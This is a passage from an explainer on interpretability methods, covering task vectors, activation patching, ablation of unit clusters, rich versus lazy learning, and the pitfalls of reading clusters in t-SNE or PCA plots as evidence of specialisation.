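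When the model identifies chains, its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states, such as $s_0$ and $s_1$, into a vector, $\lambda(s_0,s_1)$. Its second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector, $\mathbf{m}$, and a small network, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state, $s_n$:

$$\mathbf{m}=\frac{\lambda(s_0,s_1)+\lambda(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\lambda(s_{n-1},s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction}=\psi(s_n,\mathbf{m})$$

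The prediction gives a probability for each possible next state. In t-SNE plots for a model trained on 64 chains, the task vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and well-separated clusters, one per chain, later.

For the patching test, Gibson and colleagues used a model trained on 128 chains. They ran it on a sequence from one chain (the donor), saved the second attention layer's output at every position, and used these vectors to overwrite the ones for a sequence from another chain (the recipient). If the vectors identify the chain, the model should apply the donor chain's transition probabilities to the recipient's current state. Suppose that state 3 usually leads to state 7 in chain A and to state 2 in chain B. If a sequence from chain A has reached state 3 and the patch comes from chain B, the model should predict state 2. Copying the donor's prediction would usually give a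 different result, because the donor sequence may be in another state at that point.

They compared the model with an ideal predictor that infers the chain from the donor sequence and applies it to the recipient's current state. If $D$ is the average KL divergence between the ideal predictions and the model's, and $D_0$ is the divergence between the ideal predictions and equal probabilities for all ten states, the similarity is

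$$\text{similarity}=e^{-D/D_0}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a model that gave all ten states equal probability would score about 0.37. Gibson and colleagues chart the scores but don't list the values. The unpatched model was similar to the ideal predictor for its own chain, and the patched model was similar to the one for the donor's chain.

This is evidence that the small model both encodes the task information and uses it. It is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy would be, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right probabilities for another chain.

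They had located the relevant components by ablation. For each connection between components, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the model's predictions changed. With minor adjustments, models restricted to the most important connections kept much of their performance.

The model shows no sign of specialisation by task. All the chains pass through the same attention layers and small networks, and the task vector determines which probabilities the last of these networks uses. A network can therefore have well-separated clusters, and clearly rely on them, without having a separate part for each task.

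### Disabling groups of units

Neuroscientists have tested specialisation more directly in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their activity back into themselves. They trained one with 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus, while others required it to respond in the opposite direction or compare two stimuli.

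For each unit and task, they calculated the task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies between the stimuli in that task. This gave every unit 20 numbers, one per task. They used k-means to sort the units into about 15 clusters, then plotted each unit as a point with t-SNE, coloured by cluster. The colours and positions came from the same numbers, so their agreement was weak evidence. A unit could also matter in a task without having a high task variance, for example if it stayed active whatever the stimulus.

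The researchers then disabled each cluster in turn and measured performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Others mattered for different types of tasks.

The clearest result came from two tasks in which the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to base its decision only on the first kind in one task and only on the second kind in the other. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Disabling the first group made the network fail the first task but left the other decision tasks intact, while disabling the second group made it fail the second task, a pattern called a double dissociation. Disabling the third group harmed all the decision tasks.

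The network had specialised parts, but they did not match the tasks one to one. One cluster served both simple decisions and tasks in which the network had to remember a stimulus and compare it with a later one. The researchers concluded that the units had specialised in processes that several tasks share.

Their other experiments show that a network can learn the same tasks without many specialised clusters. They trained 256 networks with different designs and counted the clusters in those that reached at least 90% on every task. The number ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest that their method allowed. It depended mostly on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. More than 80% of the networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity had over five clusters, while about 80% of those whose units levelled off had only two.

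### When clusters and function come apart

The two arithmetic networks show that a plot can contain clusters that don't affect the output. A researcher could use this to make a plot show almost anything. Suppose a layer has two extra units whose outgoing weights are all zero, so they don't affect the output. If the inputs for the chosen prompts are linearly independent, we can choose incoming weights that give these units any values we like for each prompt. The values could trace the elephant that Chari and Pachter drew with cells. If the elephant is large enough, it dominates the distances between activations, and a PCA plot shows it clearly while every answer stays the same.

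Training can leave behind variation in the activations that the output doesn't use. Ordinary training changes weights to improve the output, so it doesn't directly push the network to remove activity that has no effect on the output. Adding a penalty on large weights does.

A network can also rely on information that the plot doesn't show. For example, Network 1 could drop $c$ and store $t$ as 0.01 or -0.01 instead of 100 or -100. Its answers would stay the same if the next layer computed $a+100\,t\,b$. But the activation for 7 + 2 would then be $(0.01,7,2)$, and its nearest neighbour would be $(-0.01,7,2)$, the activation for 7 - 2. These are 0.02 apart, while the next nearest activation is 1 away. t-SNE would put each sum beside the matching difference, with no clusters for the tasks, yet reversing the sign of $t$ would still turn addition into subtraction.

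The same thing can happen in any pair of linear layers. If $W_1$ produces the hidden activations and $W_2$ turns them into the output, then for every invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$$

The output is unchanged, but each hidden activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $G\mathbf{h}$. The matrix $G$ can stretch the direction that separates two tasks until their activations form distant clusters, or shrink it until the clusters overlap.

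Trained networks can differ in a similar way to these artificial ones. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to judge a blob's horizontal position in an image in one context and its vertical position in the other. The size of the random starting weights determined how the networks solved the problem.

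With large starting weights, the weights into the hidden layer stayed close to their random values. The layer spread the inputs over many dimensions, and most of the learning happened in the weights that read out the answer. Flesch and colleagues call this "lazy" learning. With small starting weights, the networks learned more slowly but developed hidden units suited to the tasks. They call this "rich" learning. In these networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context.

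Flesch and colleagues used multidimensional scaling and a statistical model of the distances to show that both rich and lazy networks separated the two contexts in the hidden layer. But ablation affected the two kinds of network differently. In the rich networks, removing the units that responded in only one context cut accuracy to about 70%, while removing the units that responded in both did no harm. Removing the units for one task harmed performance only on that task. In the lazy networks, it made no substantial difference which type of unit they removed.

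The separation of the contexts therefore could not show whether the units were specialised. The difference also depended on more than the starting weights. When Flesch and colleagues penalised large weights, networks with large starting weights developed the same kind of structure as the rich networks.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

Patching can create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. When the researcher changed $t$ to 100 for 7 - 2, the layer held $(100,7,2,-2)$, where $t$ indicates addition and $c$ indicates subtraction. A third network might normally answer $a+c$ but switch to $a+tb/100$ whenever the two formulas give different results. The patch would change this network's answer, even though it never uses $t$ to answer real prompts. Copying a complete activation from a real prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the copied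 activation may still conflict with activations at other tokens.

Ablation can miss information the network uses if the network has a backup. Suppose a network uses $t$ when it is available and $c$ when $t$ is zero. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both makes the network fail. To detect this, the researcher would have to ablate components in combination, which quickly takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 components has 10,296 pairs to test, and a backup may involve more than two components.

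The replacement value also matters. Suppose a unit is close to 3,000 for every prompt, as can happen with massive activations. Setting it to zero is an extreme change that may break the model, even though the unit carries no information about the task. Replacing it with its average would leave the model almost unaffected.

Replacing $t$ with its average can also be misleading. In Network 1, a sample with equal numbers of additions and subtractions gives $t$ an average of 0, which matches no real prompt. If the sample contains three additions for every subtraction, the average is 50, and the answer for 7 and 2 becomes 8. Taking $t$ from a randomly chosen prompt ensures that the value is a real one, but in a balanced sample about half of the replacements come from the same task and change nothing. Researchers should try more than one kind of replacement and report how the results differ.

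Two controls help with patching. Patching in activations from a donor prompt with the recipient's own task should leave the answer unchanged. A random change of the same size to the activations should not switch the output to the donor's task. If the random change has as much effect as the real patch, the patch's effect probably has little to do with the task.

The table below combines the two kinds of evidence. "Clusters" means groups the researcher has confirmed in the original activations, and "an effect" means a patch makes the network perform the donor's task on the recipient's input. A loss of accuracy after ablation is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the ablated part matters. None of the four results establishes specialisation, which also requires a double dissociation.

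| | Patch has an effect | Patch has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Supports separability, encoding and use at the patched location | Supports separability and encoding. The network may ignore the information, or it may have a backup |
| No clusters | Supports encoding and use. The plot has missed information that the network can use | Supports none of the claims, but doesn't refute encoding or use, since the information may be spread out or stored elsewhere |
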